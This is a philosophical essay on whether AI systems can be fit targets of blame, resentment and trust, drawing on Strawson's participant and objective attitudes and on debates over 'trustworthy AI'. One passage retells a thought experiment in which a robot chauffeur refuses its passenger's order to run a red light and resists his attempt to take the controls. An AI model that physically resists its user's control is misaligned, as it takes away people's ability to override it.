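# Whether AI systems can be fit targets of blame and resentment: the participant attitude, tools and machines

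## Strawson's two attitudes and what blame is

To blame someone, in the ordinary moral sense, is to hold a wrong against them. Blame often comes with resentment, the anger people feel when they think someone has treated them with too little regard. The standard targets are adult humans. Most people would agree that resenting a geyser or a word processor is some kind of mistake, even if they have shouted at a computer. The boundary is harder to place with artificial intelligence (AI), because some AI systems pursue goals over many steps, hold conversations and apologise when a user points out an error. Whether such a system could be a fit target of blame depends on what blame is and what a target of blame has to be like. Philosophers who argue about either question still tend to start from P. F. Strawson's 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*.

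The lecture is about determinism, not machines. Determinism is roughly the thesis that past events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including human actions. Strawson's "optimists" think that blame and punishment can survive the truth of determinism, because these practices would still regulate behaviour in useful ways. His "pessimists" reply that usefulness is the wrong basis for blame, since a person has to deserve it, and desert requires a kind of freedom that determinism rules out. Strawson wanted a compromise. McGeer (2014), in *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism*, sets out the terms: the optimists must concede that blame is a response to what a person has done, and the pessimists must drop their demand for a special metaphysical freedom. According to Strawson, the optimists had left out the everyday feelings that people have when others hurt or help them, not a hidden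 fact about the will.

### Reactive attitudes and quality of will

Suppose someone treads on your foot in a crowded train (in Strawson's example it is a hand). It may hurt no more if they looked at you and then stamped than if they lost their balance, but you resent the deliberate stamp. The difference is the *quality of will* behind the act, meaning the good will, ill will or indifference towards you that it shows. Strawson starts from what he calls a commonplace, that people mind very much about this. Sometimes the attitude is the whole injury, as with an insult. Gratitude also depends on quality of will, since a benefit that reaches you as an accidental by-product of somebody's plans does not call for thanks.

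Strawson calls such feelings *reactive attitudes*. He thinks they rest on a demand that other people show us some reasonable degree of regard, and resentment is what we feel when someone flouts that demand. Forgiveness is also a reactive attitude. Someone who asks for forgiveness admits that their conduct showed an attitude worth resenting, and disowns that attitude. The person who forgives them accepts this and lets the resentment go. On this account, a speaker can apologize only if they had an attitude to disown, whatever words they use.

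Hieronymi (2020), in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, describes all these feelings with one formula: *x* reacts to the quality of *y*'s will towards *z*. When you resent the stamper, *x* and *z* are the same person. When another passenger is indignant on your behalf, all three are different. When the stamper feels guilty, *x* and *y* are the same person. Strawson thought that these feelings are connected in human beings. Someone who resented slights to himself and felt guilt over his slights to others, but never felt indignation for a third party, would be a "moral solipsist", and Strawson doubted that such a person was conceivable. Many negative feelings don't fit the formula. Hieronymi counts frustration and disappointment, when contrasted with resentment, as objective attitudes, so a passenger can be frustrated by a late train without seeing the delay as a slight.

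### Excuses and exemptions

Two different kinds of plea can remove resentment. One is the *excuse*, such as "I was pushed" or "I didn't see your foot." An excuse shows that the person who trod on your foot may have had all the regard for you that you could ask for. That person remains someone you could resent for a later injury if it came from malice.

"He's only two" works differently. It is an *exemption*, which removes the toddler from the range of resentment altogether, at least for now. (The labels come from the philosopher Gary Watson, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes; Strawson just speaks of two groups of considerations.) An exemption can apply even if the toddler stamped on purpose and laughed about it. Strawson also describes a milder exemption for adults who are temporarily not themselves, for instance under great strain or acting on a hypnotist's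 suggestion, but he passes over it quickly. He is more interested in young children and people with severe mental disorders.

You still see both the clumsy passenger who steps on your foot and the malicious one as people to deal with person to person. You don't resent the clumsy passenger, but you resent the malicious one because you see them that way. With the toddler, you move your foot or start thinking about how to teach him not to do that.

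Strawson says surprisingly little about what the toddler lacks. Russell, in *Free Will and Moral Sentiments*, collects the hints from the lecture: a grip on reality, the ability to be reasoned with, a moral sense that includes being prone to reactive attitudes oneself, and some awareness of one's own conscious purposes. Russell thinks this is too little to support the argument. Strawson dismisses the worry that determinism exempts everybody by saying that abnormality cannot be the universal condition. That is true, but the toddler is presumably exempt because he *can't* do certain things, and an incapacity could in principle be universal.

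The objection was aimed at Strawson's treatment of free will, but it matters at least as much for any new kind of being. An AI system is neither an abnormal adult nor an immature one, so it is useful to ask which capacities it has, but not how far it departs from the human norm. Later philosophers have tried to specify the relevant capacities. R. Jay Wallace, whose theory Russell goes on to discuss, requires the power to grasp and apply moral reasons and to control one's behaviour in their light. McGeer draws a similar condition from Strawson's own idea of a demand, arguing that it makes sense to direct reactive attitudes only at agents who can understand the demand and live up to it.

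### The participant and the objective attitude

You take what Strawson calls the *participant attitude* towards the two adults on the train. You treat them as parties to a relationship, however brief, in which you can resent, thank, forgive and argue. The alternative is the *objective attitude*, in which you see someone as a thing to be understood, managed, treated, trained or perhaps just avoided. Bennett (2008) says in *Accountability (II)* that taking the objective attitude towards something is, at its core, inquiring into how it is built or how it works.

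Strawson says the objective attitude can include fear, repulsion, pity and even some kinds of love. It excludes resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and the love that two adults have for each other. He adds that if your attitude towards someone is wholly objective, you can fight him or negotiate with him, but you can at most pretend to quarrel or reason with him.

Strawson's objective attitude is a way of looking at human beings, and not only those who are incapable of ordinary relationships. A woman worn out by rows with her brother may start to think of him as a case, noting what sets him off and planning Christmas around it. Strawson mentions this kind of refuge from "the strains of involvement", and adds that people also step back for reasons of policy or out of curiosity. He doubts that anyone can keep it up for long with a normal adult. Later writers who speak of an objective attitude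 towards tools are stretching his term, because with a tool there is no involvement to take refuge from. The stretch is reasonable, but it loses the tension between the objective and participant attitudes that he found most interesting.

Strawson also lets the two attitudes mix. Parents cannot treat a small child as a full participant, but it would be strange for them to treat the child purely as an object of training. They scold and thank the child somewhat ahead of its understanding, and these rehearsals gradually become genuine scolding and thanks. A psychoanalyst suspends ordinary resentment towards a patient so that the suspension will become unnecessary. These cases suggest that a being need not be either a person or a thing. But the child and the patient are both entering or returning to ordinary relationships, and Strawson does not discuss a being that stays permanently in between.

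### Blaming the frost and blaming the plumber

When we say that the frost is to blame for a burst pipe, we are naming a cause, and we may well be right. Brink and Nelkin (2024) give the example of blaming the weather for a road closure, and distinguish this from the blame that only responsible agents can deserve. If the pipe burst because a plumber knew it needed insulation and couldn't be bothered to install it, the plumber is to blame in the causal sense and also in a sense that involves reproach.

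A person who sets off an explosion by flipping a switch, with no reason to expect one, has caused it but may not deserve reproach. If you forgive the plumber, you give up your resentment but still believe that his negligence burst the pipe, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) credits to Hieronymi. "The AI system was to blame for the accident" can mean either that the system caused the accident or that it deserves reproach, and the causal claim is often uncontroversial.

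Philosophers disagree about what the further ingredient is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts their answers into four families. Some hold that blame is a judgement, for example that a person has shown ill will. But a bank robber's accomplice can make that judgement about the robber and admire him for it rather than blame him. Wallace and others following Strawson say that blame needs an emotion such as resentment or indignation. Critics answer that people blame Nero for burning Rome while feeling little or nothing. A third family adds a desire that the person had acted better, or a change in one's relationship with them. The fourth defines blame by its function, often as a form of protest, but its defenders then have to explain the blame that people keep to themselves. Resentment matters most for what follows, because the claim that machines are the wrong sort of target is most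 plausible for resentment and much less plausible for a dispassionate negative judgement.

### Three senses of responsibility

Even with causes set aside, "responsible" covers several things, and a being might be responsible in one sense without being responsible in another.

*Attributability* means that an act reveals something about the agent that we can judge them for. A man who sneers at a waiter's accent shows contempt, and we can judge him contemptuous for it, however he came to be that way.

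*Answerability* means we can properly ask the agent for its reasons. A surgeon who chose the riskier of two operations owes the patient an explanation, even if the choice was a good one.

*Accountability* means that we can properly hold an agent to demands and respond with resentment or sanctions if the agent fails to meet them. A friend who borrowed your savings and lied about where the money went is accountable to you.

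The distinction between attributability and accountability comes from an exchange between Watson and the philosopher Susan Wolf, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. The hard case is someone whose wretched upbringing made it overwhelmingly difficult to learn respect for other people. Their cruelty is attributable to them and reflects what they value, but it is a separate question whether it is fair to hold them accountable for it. Accountability, which is where Strawson's resentment belongs, exposes a person to adverse treatment, so it raises questions of fairness that a judgement of character alone does not.

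### Fitting blame and useful blame

Fear is *fitting* when the thing feared is dangerous, even if the fear is useless or harmful, as when it makes a climber's hands shake. Many philosophers treat resentment similarly. They think it represents its target as having certain features, and is fitting if the target has them. They disagree about how much it represents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, Peter Graham holds that a resentful person thinks the target violated a moral requirement of respect. Jada Twedt Strabbing adds the thought that the target could have acted with a better will, and Gideon Rosen includes the thought that the target deserves to suffer. The more thoughts resentment contains, the more ways it can be mistaken and the fewer beings it will fit.

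Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible is just asking whom it would do some good to punish or reward. Bennett takes this view seriously before rejecting it. It draws the line in about the right place, because people too young or too ill to be blameworthy are mostly people on whom moral pressure has no effect. But it gets the nature of blame wrong, because blame involves something like hostility, and someone applying pressure purely to improve behaviour could do it cheerfully. There is also the old objection that blaming someone could, in unusual circumstances, do a great deal of good even though the person is innocent.

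Even if we would be better off blaming some being, the blame might not fit it. McGeer reads Strawson as a sophisticated consequentialist and thinks he kept an important place for the good that blame does in regulating behaviour. She acknowledges that this is a minority view, but she too agrees that efficacy cannot be the only reason for blaming.

### Which comes first, the practice or the fact?

Readers of Strawson disagree about whether we hold people responsible because they *are* responsible, or whether their being responsible consists in their place in our practice of holding one another responsible. This dispute affects any argument built on his account.

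Watson read Strawson in the second way, on which the practice comes first. On this reading, there is no independent fact of responsibility that resentment has to match, and the practice expresses our concerns and demands about how we treat one another. The lecture supports this reading well. Strawson says that making the demand for regard simply is being prone to the reactive attitudes, and that the framework of these attitudes as a whole "neither calls for, nor permits" a justification from outside. The standard complaint is that this seems to put a community's habits of blame beyond criticism, however cruel or silly they are. Wallace answers by keeping facts about responsibility but making them depend on our practices, in which he finds a built-in commitment to fairness.

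On the fact-first reading, resentment responds to prior facts about what the agent's will was like and what the agent is capable of. Strawson's text supports this reading too. He says we give up resenting a deranged man because we see him as incapacitated for ordinary relationships, and we can be right or wrong about that. Neither reading can simply be taken from the later literature, since some of the claims that grew out of Strawson's lecture misinterpret or distort it, according to Alvarez in *P. F. Strawson, Moral Theories and 'The Problem of Blame'*. Hieronymi thinks Strawson's real argument rests on a picture of what moral demands and moral relationships are, and that most readers have missed it.

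If the facts come first, a whole society that resented its AI systems could be mistaken. But if the practice comes first, a settled and pervasive habit of resenting them would itself give some support to treating them as fit targets of resentment. That support would be limited, because Strawson leaves plenty of room for criticism *within* the practice, which includes exemptions. People already tend to stop resenting someone when they learn that he could not have understood what they were demanding of him. Someone who resents a machine can likewise be asked to check whether it could have understood the demand.

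## Why blaming a geyser or a word processor makes no sense

Suppose a geyser scalds a walker who stands too close, and an ordinary word processor, with no AI assistant built in, crashes and destroys a student's night of work. The walker and the student can both blame these things in the causal sense, as Bennett says we may blame a faulty compass for an accident. But he thinks that anyone who blames in the sense of reproaching must believe that the target is personal. If the walker reproached the geyser, most of us would think she had made a mistake.

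There are at least two explanations of what she got wrong, and people tend to confuse them. One is about what people assume about a target when they resent it, and the other is about what they are trying to do when they blame it.

### The argument from ill will

1. To resent something for a harm is to take the harm to show its ill will or disregard towards someone.
2. Only a being that has attitudes towards others can show ill will or disregard.
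3. The geyser and the word processor have no attitudes towards anyone.
4. So anyone who resents them represents them as having something they lack.

Premise 1 is Strawson's idea that reactive attitudes respond to quality of will. Hieronymi (2024), in *Strawson's Ethical Naturalism*, illustrates it with a flat tyre. You may be frustrated to find the tyre flat, but you don't resent it for losing air, or if you do, you recognise that as a mistake. If you believe that someone let the air out on purpose, with you in mind, the inconvenience is the same, but you now have a person to resent instead of just a tyre to be frustrated by.

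The premise assumes that resentment has content that can be accurate or inaccurate. Alvarez reads Strawson this way, taking reactive attitudes to be emotions informed by considerations about what other people intend and are capable of. David Shoemaker finds a less intellectual view in Strawson, on which reactive anger is merely a natural response to discerning another's will. Alvarez disagrees, but the dispute makes little difference to the walker's case, because even Shoemaker's version requires another will to discern.

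Premise 2 depends on what "disregard" means. The disregard we resent in each other comes from someone who gives weight to some things and gave none to us. A driver who soaks you because he couldn't be bothered to slow down did care about getting home. Nothing matters to a geyser, so although people call nature indifferent, a geyser that scalds a bystander doesn't show the kind of indifference that would make resentment fitting. The word processor is a slightly harder case because it keeps track of some things, such as whether a document has unsaved changes. But it does so much as a thermostat keeps track of the temperature, and neither the student nor her interests play any part in the process.

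The argument shows that resenting a geyser would be unfitting, not that it is impossible. A walker who believes that a spirit lives in the geyser and sent the water to punish her can resent that spirit wholeheartedly. She understands resentment but is wrong about geysers. Bennett's condition rules out only sincere reproach from a walker who is sure that she is dealing with hot water and pressure. Such a walker can still act out a reproach, or feel a flash of resentment that conflicts with her own beliefs.

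### The argument from address

1. To blame someone is to make a demand of them: that they show proper regard, and answer for it when they have not.
2. A demand needs an addressee who can grasp it.
3. The geyser and the word processor cannot grasp a demand.
4. So blame addressed to them fails as a demand.

Beglin (2024), in *The Participant Attitude and the Moral Psychology of Responsibility*, traces this line of thought to Gary Watson. Those who follow Watson hold that some reactive attitudes communicate moral demands, and that this limits when the attitudes are intelligible. Stephen Darwall's example of somebody standing on your foot, which Miller discusses in *"Freedom and Resentment" and Consequentialism*, helps show what a demand adds. Your pain gives him a reason to move, but it also gives everybody else a reason to help, and he differs from them only in how easily he can help. According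 to Darwall, demanding that he move gives him a very different sort of reason.

The walker's burn gives a passer-by a reason to fetch cold water, but neither the burn nor a demand gives the geyser a reason to do anything, because geysers do not act on reasons. The student could restart her word processor, but if she typed a furious letter to it, the program would check her spelling without responding to the complaint.

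The claim that blame is a demand is easier to doubt than the claim that resentment responds to ill will. People blame the dead, and they blame colleagues without saying a word to anyone, so it isn't obvious what they are demanding or from whom. A defender can reply that such blame has the form of a demand even if nobody delivers it, and that it is enough if the target could once have understood it. That condition includes the dead, who could have understood the demand when they were alive, and excludes a geyser.

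As with resentment, the walker can say the words, but she can't make a demand of the geyser by saying them, any more than she could make a bet with it. This failure is different from pointlessness. Telling an unrepentant bully what you think of him may be pointless, because he will do it again tomorrow even though he understands you, but you have still addressed the right person. Shouting at the geyser may do some good if it makes the walker feel better or warns other people to stand back.

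Bennett imagines a large circle within which reactive feelings can be appropriate. Inside it are smaller circles where these feelings would do so much harm that it is prudent to keep them out, as when a psychoanalyst treats a patient. The geyser lies outside the large circle, so resenting it is inappropriate whether or not resentment would help.

The argument from ill will and the argument from address both rule out blaming geysers and word processors, so these cases can't show which argument explains more. A toddler who stamps on your foot on purpose is a better test. Alvarez says that the agents Strawson exempts may be able to harm us, and even to mean it, though we think them incapable of *wronging* us. The toddler's stamp does seem to show an attitude, so the argument from ill will gives little reason not to blame him. The argument from address gives a stronger reason, since he cannot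 yet grasp what you would be demanding.

Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, suggests that dogs playing in a park may also be agents of some sort, following tacit rules, without being moral agents. He holds that only moral agents are open to reactive attitudes, and that computers and cars are not moral agents. A geyser lacks all the relevant features, so an AI system could differ from a geyser in some way and still not meet the condition in either argument.

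### Somebody made the word processor

Nobody made the geyser, and it has no purpose. It isn't supposed to erupt on the hour or leave walkers unharmed, so an early eruption is not a malfunction. The word processor can be defective because its makers designed it for a purpose. Likewise, we call Bennett's compass faulty only because a compass is meant to point north.

A defect does not make the program blameworthy, but it gives the student a reason to ask about the people who made it. Suppose the developers knew that the autosave failed on long documents and released the program anyway because they cared more about their deadline than about other people's work. The student can resent them. Neither argument against blaming the program applies to them, because their conduct showed disregard for users and they can understand a complaint about it. But if no reasonable amount of testing would have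 caught the bug, the developers have an excuse and there may be nobody to resent, even though the program is still defective. The student may also have lost her work because she turned the autosave off herself.

A warden who took down a geyser's warning sign because it spoiled the view is also at fault, but for failing to protect walkers, since he didn't cause any flaw in the geyser. A flaw in a word processor, however, may be the direct result of somebody's carelessness, so "this stupid program" can be a bad-tempered but true criticism of the people who made it.

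Beglin draws from Hieronymi's work a view of resentment as a protest against a threat. If someone treats you as though you don't count and such treatment becomes common, you do count for less in your community, whether or not you should. Being scalded by a geyser doesn't lower anyone's standing, but a company that destroys its customers' work and shows no concern can pose this kind of threat. Beglin thinks such an account of the participant attitude gives too much weight to the effects of what people do and too little to their agency. Even so, it explains why the student might care whether her loss was an accident or a business decision.

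### Frustration, fury and swearing at the screen

People have strong feelings about objects, and many of those feelings involve no mistake. Frustration is an objective attitude and doesn't require ill will behind the loss, so the student can be frustrated about the crash without being mistaken. The walker can likewise be frightened of the geyser. Relief differs from gratitude in the same way that frustration differs from resentment. If an unsteady board takes your weight when you need it, Hieronymi says, you feel relieved, not grateful. Similarly, if the word processor had recovered the file, the student would have had good reason to feel relieved but no reason to thank it.

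Anger is harder to classify. A man whose car won't start may call it names and kick the tyre. He may just be frustrated and need an outlet, in which case he has no reactive attitude. He may feel for a second that the car is doing this *to him*, which is resentment, and which tends to fade once he notices it. Or he may be angry with the garage that serviced the car last week, and kick the car because it is the only thing within reach. That would be a reactive attitude with a suitable target, the garage.

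One way to tell resentment from frustration is that a good excuse tends to dissolve resentment but does little for frustration. The student may still be frustrated after learning that the crash was nobody's fault, because she still has no essay. The test isn't perfect, since people can stay angry after accepting an excuse, but it is better evidence than what they shout. People also swear when they stub a toe, usually without blaming the furniture.

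### Could a society decide to blame its geysers?

On both arguments, whether blame is appropriate depends on facts about its target. The practice-first reading of Strawson may seem to imply that we could make geysers responsible just by starting to blame them. Critics usually press this objection with a more disturbing case, asking whether severely mentally ill people would actually be responsible if we all held them responsible.

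In *The Facts and Practices of Moral Responsibility*, De Mesel and Heyndels think that our practice of holding people responsible fixes the criteria for responsibility, such as having certain mental capacities. Whether a particular being meets those criteria depends on how the world is. They reject the view that the practice also fixes who is responsible, because holding someone responsible would then make them so, and we could never hold the wrong person responsible.

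Calling a chair a table is a comparable mistake. If everybody did it for long enough, the word "table" would come to include chairs. But the chairs would not have changed, and they still wouldn't be tables in the word's current sense.

A society that systematically reproached its geysers while knowing what geysers are would likewise mean something different from us by "responsible". Its geysers would be responsible in that new sense, but that would not show that the geyser had wronged the walker in the sense she cares about. Alvarez reaches a similar conclusion, although she doubts that Strawson put the practice first. In her view, whether a being has the relevant capacities does not depend on anyone's attitude towards it, so an entire community can be wrong about this.

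Hieronymi allows the practice to vary more. She imagines a society whose members all have, by nature, only as much self-control, attention and memory as we have when fairly drunk. Many of the outbursts that we find insulting would not count as insults there, so people would not have to keep overlooking them, because the demands people make on each other adjust to what people can ordinarily do. But this adjustment only changes which conduct counts as disregard among beings capable of regard, so it does not make sense of blaming a geyser, which has no will.

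A remaining worry is that a society that had drifted into blaming geysers could not be criticised by its own standards. Hieronymi replies to the general form of this worry that people can criticise the standards around them by appealing to ideals, such as equality or the avoidance of pain, even though others may contest those ideals. I suspect a simpler criticism is enough for geysers. A geyser cannot make excuses or apologise, so this society would have nothing to accept and nobody to forgive, and its reproaches would lack most of the practice that once gave them a point.

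### Whom the objective attitude shuts out

The limits of the practice are more troubling among human beings. Bagnoli (2021), in *The objective stance and the boundary problem*, argues that when we take the objective attitude towards people, we help to decide who belongs to the moral community rather than neutrally recording it. She compares this with the problem in democratic theory of who counts as a member of the people, and on what grounds. Her starkest example is the treatment of displaced people who enter Mediterranean ports. A policymaker who sees them only as a threat to national security puts them outside the community whose complaints count.

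Bagnoli is writing about a boundary between people, not about objects, but her argument implies that we can't show a being is an unfit target of blame by pointing out that we already treat it as something to manage. People have treated one another that way for bad reasons. We have to look at what the being is like, as in the two numbered arguments.

Her discussion also shows how withholding blame from a person differs from withholding it from a geyser. We often withhold blame from a person because it would be unfair, as when we decline to resent someone for compulsive behaviour. Someone who cannot understand the resentment may also feel attacked without knowing why. But withholding blame can harm people too, because children and some adults learn what they have done to others partly from the anger it causes. Even when we take the objective attitude towards a person, we still have duties towards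 them.

Resentment can't hurt the geyser, and the walker who calms down spares it no harm and deprives it of no benefit. So the mistake in blaming it cannot be that the blame is unfair to it. People shut out of a community can also resent their exclusion. Bagnoli treats that resentment as a claim to moral standing, a claim that geysers and word processors do not make.

### Room for a third attitude

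The participant and objective attitudes may not cover every way of regarding something. Beglin points to the parents of an infant. They are deeply involved in a human relationship with the baby, but they see the baby as someone to care for and raise, which is closer to the objective attitude. So involvement alone cannot define the participant attitude.

Caring about how someone treats other people isn't enough for the participant attitude either. Parents who hear that their small daughter has hurt another child at daycare may care a great deal, but mainly feel worried about how they are raising her. Beglin proposes that we take the participant attitude towards people as "normative interlocutors", whose conduct expresses an outlook that can challenge or affirm our values. A geyser has no outlook. When a word processor marks your grandmother's dialect as an error, the outlook it seems to express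 belongs to whoever wrote the rules.

In *Rage Against the Machine* (2023), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, Elizabeth Cargile Williams suggests a third stance toward machines, between the objective attitude and the participant attitude. Williams describes being incensed by a supermarket checkout that keeps locking up as if the customer were stealing, and feeling manipulated by LinkedIn's notifications. Williams also found ChatGPT's text disturbing in roughly the way a con artist is, because it sounded true without any concern for truth. Williams thinks these feelings go beyond the objective attitude because they respond to the values the machines express. But they fall short of the participant attitude because the machines cannot reason with us or help to shape the norms we live by. The third stance would allow appraisal and some personal involvement without conferring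 full responsibility or moral standing.

Williams sets aside anger at a machine for simply not working, which excludes the student's lost essay. Williams also allows that some of the feelings are aimed at designers, as with the checkout, which reflects a company's interest in preventing theft. ChatGPT is therefore the best remaining candidate for a feeling about the machine itself. But Williams concedes that a machine can communicate good will, ill will or indifference "even if none of the three is actually there". If none is there, the argument from ill will applies in full, and resenting the machine is a mistake whatever we call the stance.

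The proposal is more convincing for feelings that don't require a will. Williams compares the third stance to how we respond to art and video games, and we can find a game cynical or manipulative without thinking it has wronged us. Neither numbered argument rules out such responses, because neither depends on the participant and objective attitudes being the only two. Both arguments rule out resentment and moral demands, however many attitudes there are.

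Williams was writing about ChatGPT as it was in early 2023, and adds "at least not yet" to the claim that such machines lack the right ability to reason. The same claim about a geyser would not need that qualification.

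## Relying on a tool and trusting a person

Many philosophers think that trusting someone includes being ready to resent them if they let you down. If so, we can't fittingly trust anything that we can't fittingly blame. We can only *rely* on it, which means acting on the expectation that it will work. Trust can still seem easier to extend to machines than blame, because many people who would never resent a geyser say that they trust their brakes, their phone or an AI system.

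### Disappointment and betrayal

Annette Baier distinguished relying on someone from trusting them in her 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust*. Nguyen (2022), in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, imagines someone who walks past his door at five to twelve every day, and he comes to treat this as his signal to go and teach. If she doesn't appear one day, he may be disappointed, but he can't reasonably criticise her. If she had promised to knock and then didn't, he would feel betrayed. In the traditional example, the people of Königsberg arrange part of their day around Immanuel Kant's punctual walks, but he would not have betrayed them if he had missed one.

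Baier thought that trusting someone involves relying on their good will, "as distinct from their dependable habits" (quoted in Hatherley 2020, *Limits of trust in medical AI*). Good will may be too much to ask for. Onora O'Neill pointed out that you can trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting her to be fond of you. Later philosophers have replaced good will with, for example, a willingness to respond to being counted on (Karen Jones) or a commitment that the person is expected to meet (Katherine Hawley). *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) attributes to Baier the view that betrayal requires self-interest and an intention to harm, and concludes that a robot can disappoint us but cannot betray us. The conclusion may be right, but the requirement is too strong, since a colleague who promised to knock and couldn't be bothered has betrayed you without wanting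 to hurt you.

Betrayal is also narrower than the resentment discussed so far. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, borrows a case of a sexist employer who treats his female staff properly only because he fears legal sanctions. They know this, so they rely on him without trusting him, and he could disappoint them but not betray them. But they could still resent it if he started harassing them. So even a proof that nobody can trust AI systems would not by itself show that nobody can blame them.

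### The rope and the hand

Richard Holton's 1994 article *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* draws on Strawson to argue that trusting someone means relying on them while taking the participant attitude towards them. In one of Holton's examples, a climber can get to the top of a rock by using a rope or by taking a friend's hand. Giubilini, who retells the example on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, supposes that the rope and the friend are equally reliable. The climber still has a reason to take the hand that she doesn't have for using the rope. If she takes the hand, she relies on her friend and is also ready to feel betrayed if he doesn't make the effort to pull.

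Giubilini adds that you could calculate whether the rope will hold, and perhaps whether your friend's muscles are strong enough, but not whether he will be *willing* to use them. That is overstated, because we often predict each other's willingness correctly. But it does show that a friend can fail you by being unwilling to hold you, while a rope can only be unable to. If your friend's hand is wet and slips, he has an excuse, and you have the same sort of complaint as you would about a frayed rope.

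Holton also thinks that we can decide to trust someone without much evidence that they are reliable. *Contextual Trust* (2023) recounts his example of shop owners who hire former petty criminals and trust them in order to draw them back into the moral community. This can work because the new employee may notice the trust and want to live up to it. A rope cannot notice trust, so a climber's decision to trust a frayed rope does not make it more reliable.

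On Holton's account, trusting something requires a readiness to feel betrayed by it. Feeling betrayed is a reactive attitude, and tools are not fit targets of reactive attitudes because they can neither show us regard nor withhold it. So on this view we can rely on tools, but trusting them would be a mistake. Giubilini further concludes that we can't distrust them either.

Kirton (2018) does not accept the first step. In *Matters of Interpersonal Trust*, he argues that philosophers have conflated two things called "trust", relying on someone and feeling assured about them. He thinks how exposed we are to betrayal varies with how attached we are to a person or group, rather than with how assured we feel.

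Even if the first step is right, the argument isn't independent evidence that machines are unfit targets of blame, because it takes that as a premise. This isn't a problem for the rope, since there are separate reasons to think that resenting a rope misrepresents it, but people disagree about the premise when it is applied to AI systems. Someone who thought that an AI system could show ill will would reject the premise, and could then accept everything else Holton says and conclude that we can trust the system.

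### Looking after a rope

A careful climber inspects her rope before she uses it. She tests it with her weight, keeps track of how many falls it has taken, cuts off a worn end and eventually throws the rope away. At every stage she considers its condition and what it is likely to do, but she doesn't need to consider its attitude toward her. She isn't punishing the rope when she throws it away, or forgiving anyone when she buys another of the same make.

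People can manage an AI system in the same way, by testing it on cases where they already know the answers, monitoring it in use, repairing it, and replacing it if the repairs don't help. According to *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), people deciding whether to depend on a piece of technology look at whether it can do the task, whether it is easy to use and offers help, and whether it runs consistently. They can find out all of this without taking the participant attitude.

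Giubilini quotes Maria Rosaria Taddeo's definition of trust between machines. In it, an artificial agent divides the number of another agent's successful actions by its total number of actions and compares the result with a threshold. Agents above the threshold count as trustworthy. This is a sensible way to choose a component, but as Giubilini says, it is hard to see what the word "trust" adds to it.

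A climber can judge for herself how far to rely on her rope without slighting anyone. But if she asked her climbing partner for a record of everyone he had ever dropped, he might take offence. Lars Hertzberg, quoted in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, explains why. If I hold back from trusting someone, I keep "the ultimate judgment" about the respects in which he is to be trusted, and so I haven't really placed my trust in *him*.

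If we can test and monitor something, we can deal with it successfully, at least in those respects, without treating it as someone to resent or thank. That doesn't show that it is a mere tool, since people also audit accountants and supervise trainee surgeons, usually without insulting them.

Users can't easily check the work of some AI systems, so in practice they give up some of the ultimate judgement Hertzberg describes. This still isn't enough for trust in Holton's sense. A passenger in a lift can't inspect the cable and gives up all control over whether it holds, but she has no more reason to feel betrayed by the cable than the climber has by the rope.

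### The charge against "trustworthy AI"

In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published guidelines for "trustworthy AI". They applied the term to both the technology and the organisations that build and use it. Ryan objects to calling the technology trustworthy. He breaks trust between people into five parts. The person who trusts is confident that the other will do something, believes that they are competent to do it, and is vulnerable if they don't. She may also feel betrayed if they fail, and she expects them to act from a certain kind of motive.

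Ryan thinks AI can meet the first three conditions. We can be confident in a self-driving car, it can be competent, and we are certainly vulnerable to it. He denies that it meets the other two. Some theorists hold that trust is just a rational prediction about what someone will do, whatever their motive. On that view AI would qualify, but so would the sexist employer. Ryan concludes that the view describes reliance rather than trust.

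Ryan discusses a thought experiment in which Herman Tavani imagines riding in an autonomous car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny. Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to hospital, so he tells Johnny to drive through a red light. Johnny refuses, and resists when Tavani tries to take the controls. Tavani feels let down, but admits it would be unfair to say Johnny betrayed him, because its programming left it unable to freely do anything else. Ryan agrees, and adds that only full moral agents can betray anyone. The appeal to programming does not seem enough to settle the matter, since Strawson's lecture was about whether resentment could survive the discovery that *people* could not have done otherwise. A simpler reason not to feel betrayed is that Johnny was supposed to protect its passengers and never promised to run red lights, so a human chauffeur who refused might not have betrayed Tavani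 either.

Ryan gives two arguments that AI lacks the right motives. The first is that an AI system doesn't consciously feel anything, so nothing matters to it, and it can't be moved by the fact that somebody is counting on it. Hatherley similarly says that AI systems, unlike human clinicians, have no good will towards us. If these claims are true, they rule out the kind of trust Baier had in mind.

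Ryan's second argument is that a trusted party must be an appropriate subject of blame, and that AI systems can't be responsible for what they do. Most of his support for this concerns companies. He says it would be absurd for a car manufacturer to disclaim responsibility for a crash because its vehicle had made the decision, and that firms will be more careful if they know they will answer for the harm. That is a good reason to hold manufacturers responsible, but it doesn't show that the system isn't responsible too, since two people can both be to blame for the same accident. A company may have an incentive to use its product as a scapegoat, but that isn't evidence about what the product is capable of.

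Matthew DeCamp and Jon Tilburt put the objection more strongly in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2019, writing that "applying trust to AI is a category error". A category error is a mistake about what kind of thing something is, like asking how much Tuesday weighs. If they are right, no improvement to AI would make it a fit object of trust. Ryan's first argument doesn't support a claim this strong, because whether a system has feelings depends on the system, not on the meaning of "trust". He also restricts his case to "narrow" AI built for specific tasks, and sets more general systems aside as speculative. The charge is therefore safe for a program that flags suspicious insurance claims, but applying it to every possible AI system assumes an answer to questions about minds that the concept of trust can't settle.

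*Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports that some critics regard talk of trustworthy AI as a marketing ploy, and adds that such talk encourages people to see AI as more human than it is. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) defends a broader use of "trust" but grants that critics of that use usefully remind us that humans developed the machine and may or may not deserve trust themselves. *Who to Trust, How and Why* proposes a "duality of trust", in which we rely on the technology and trust its supplier.

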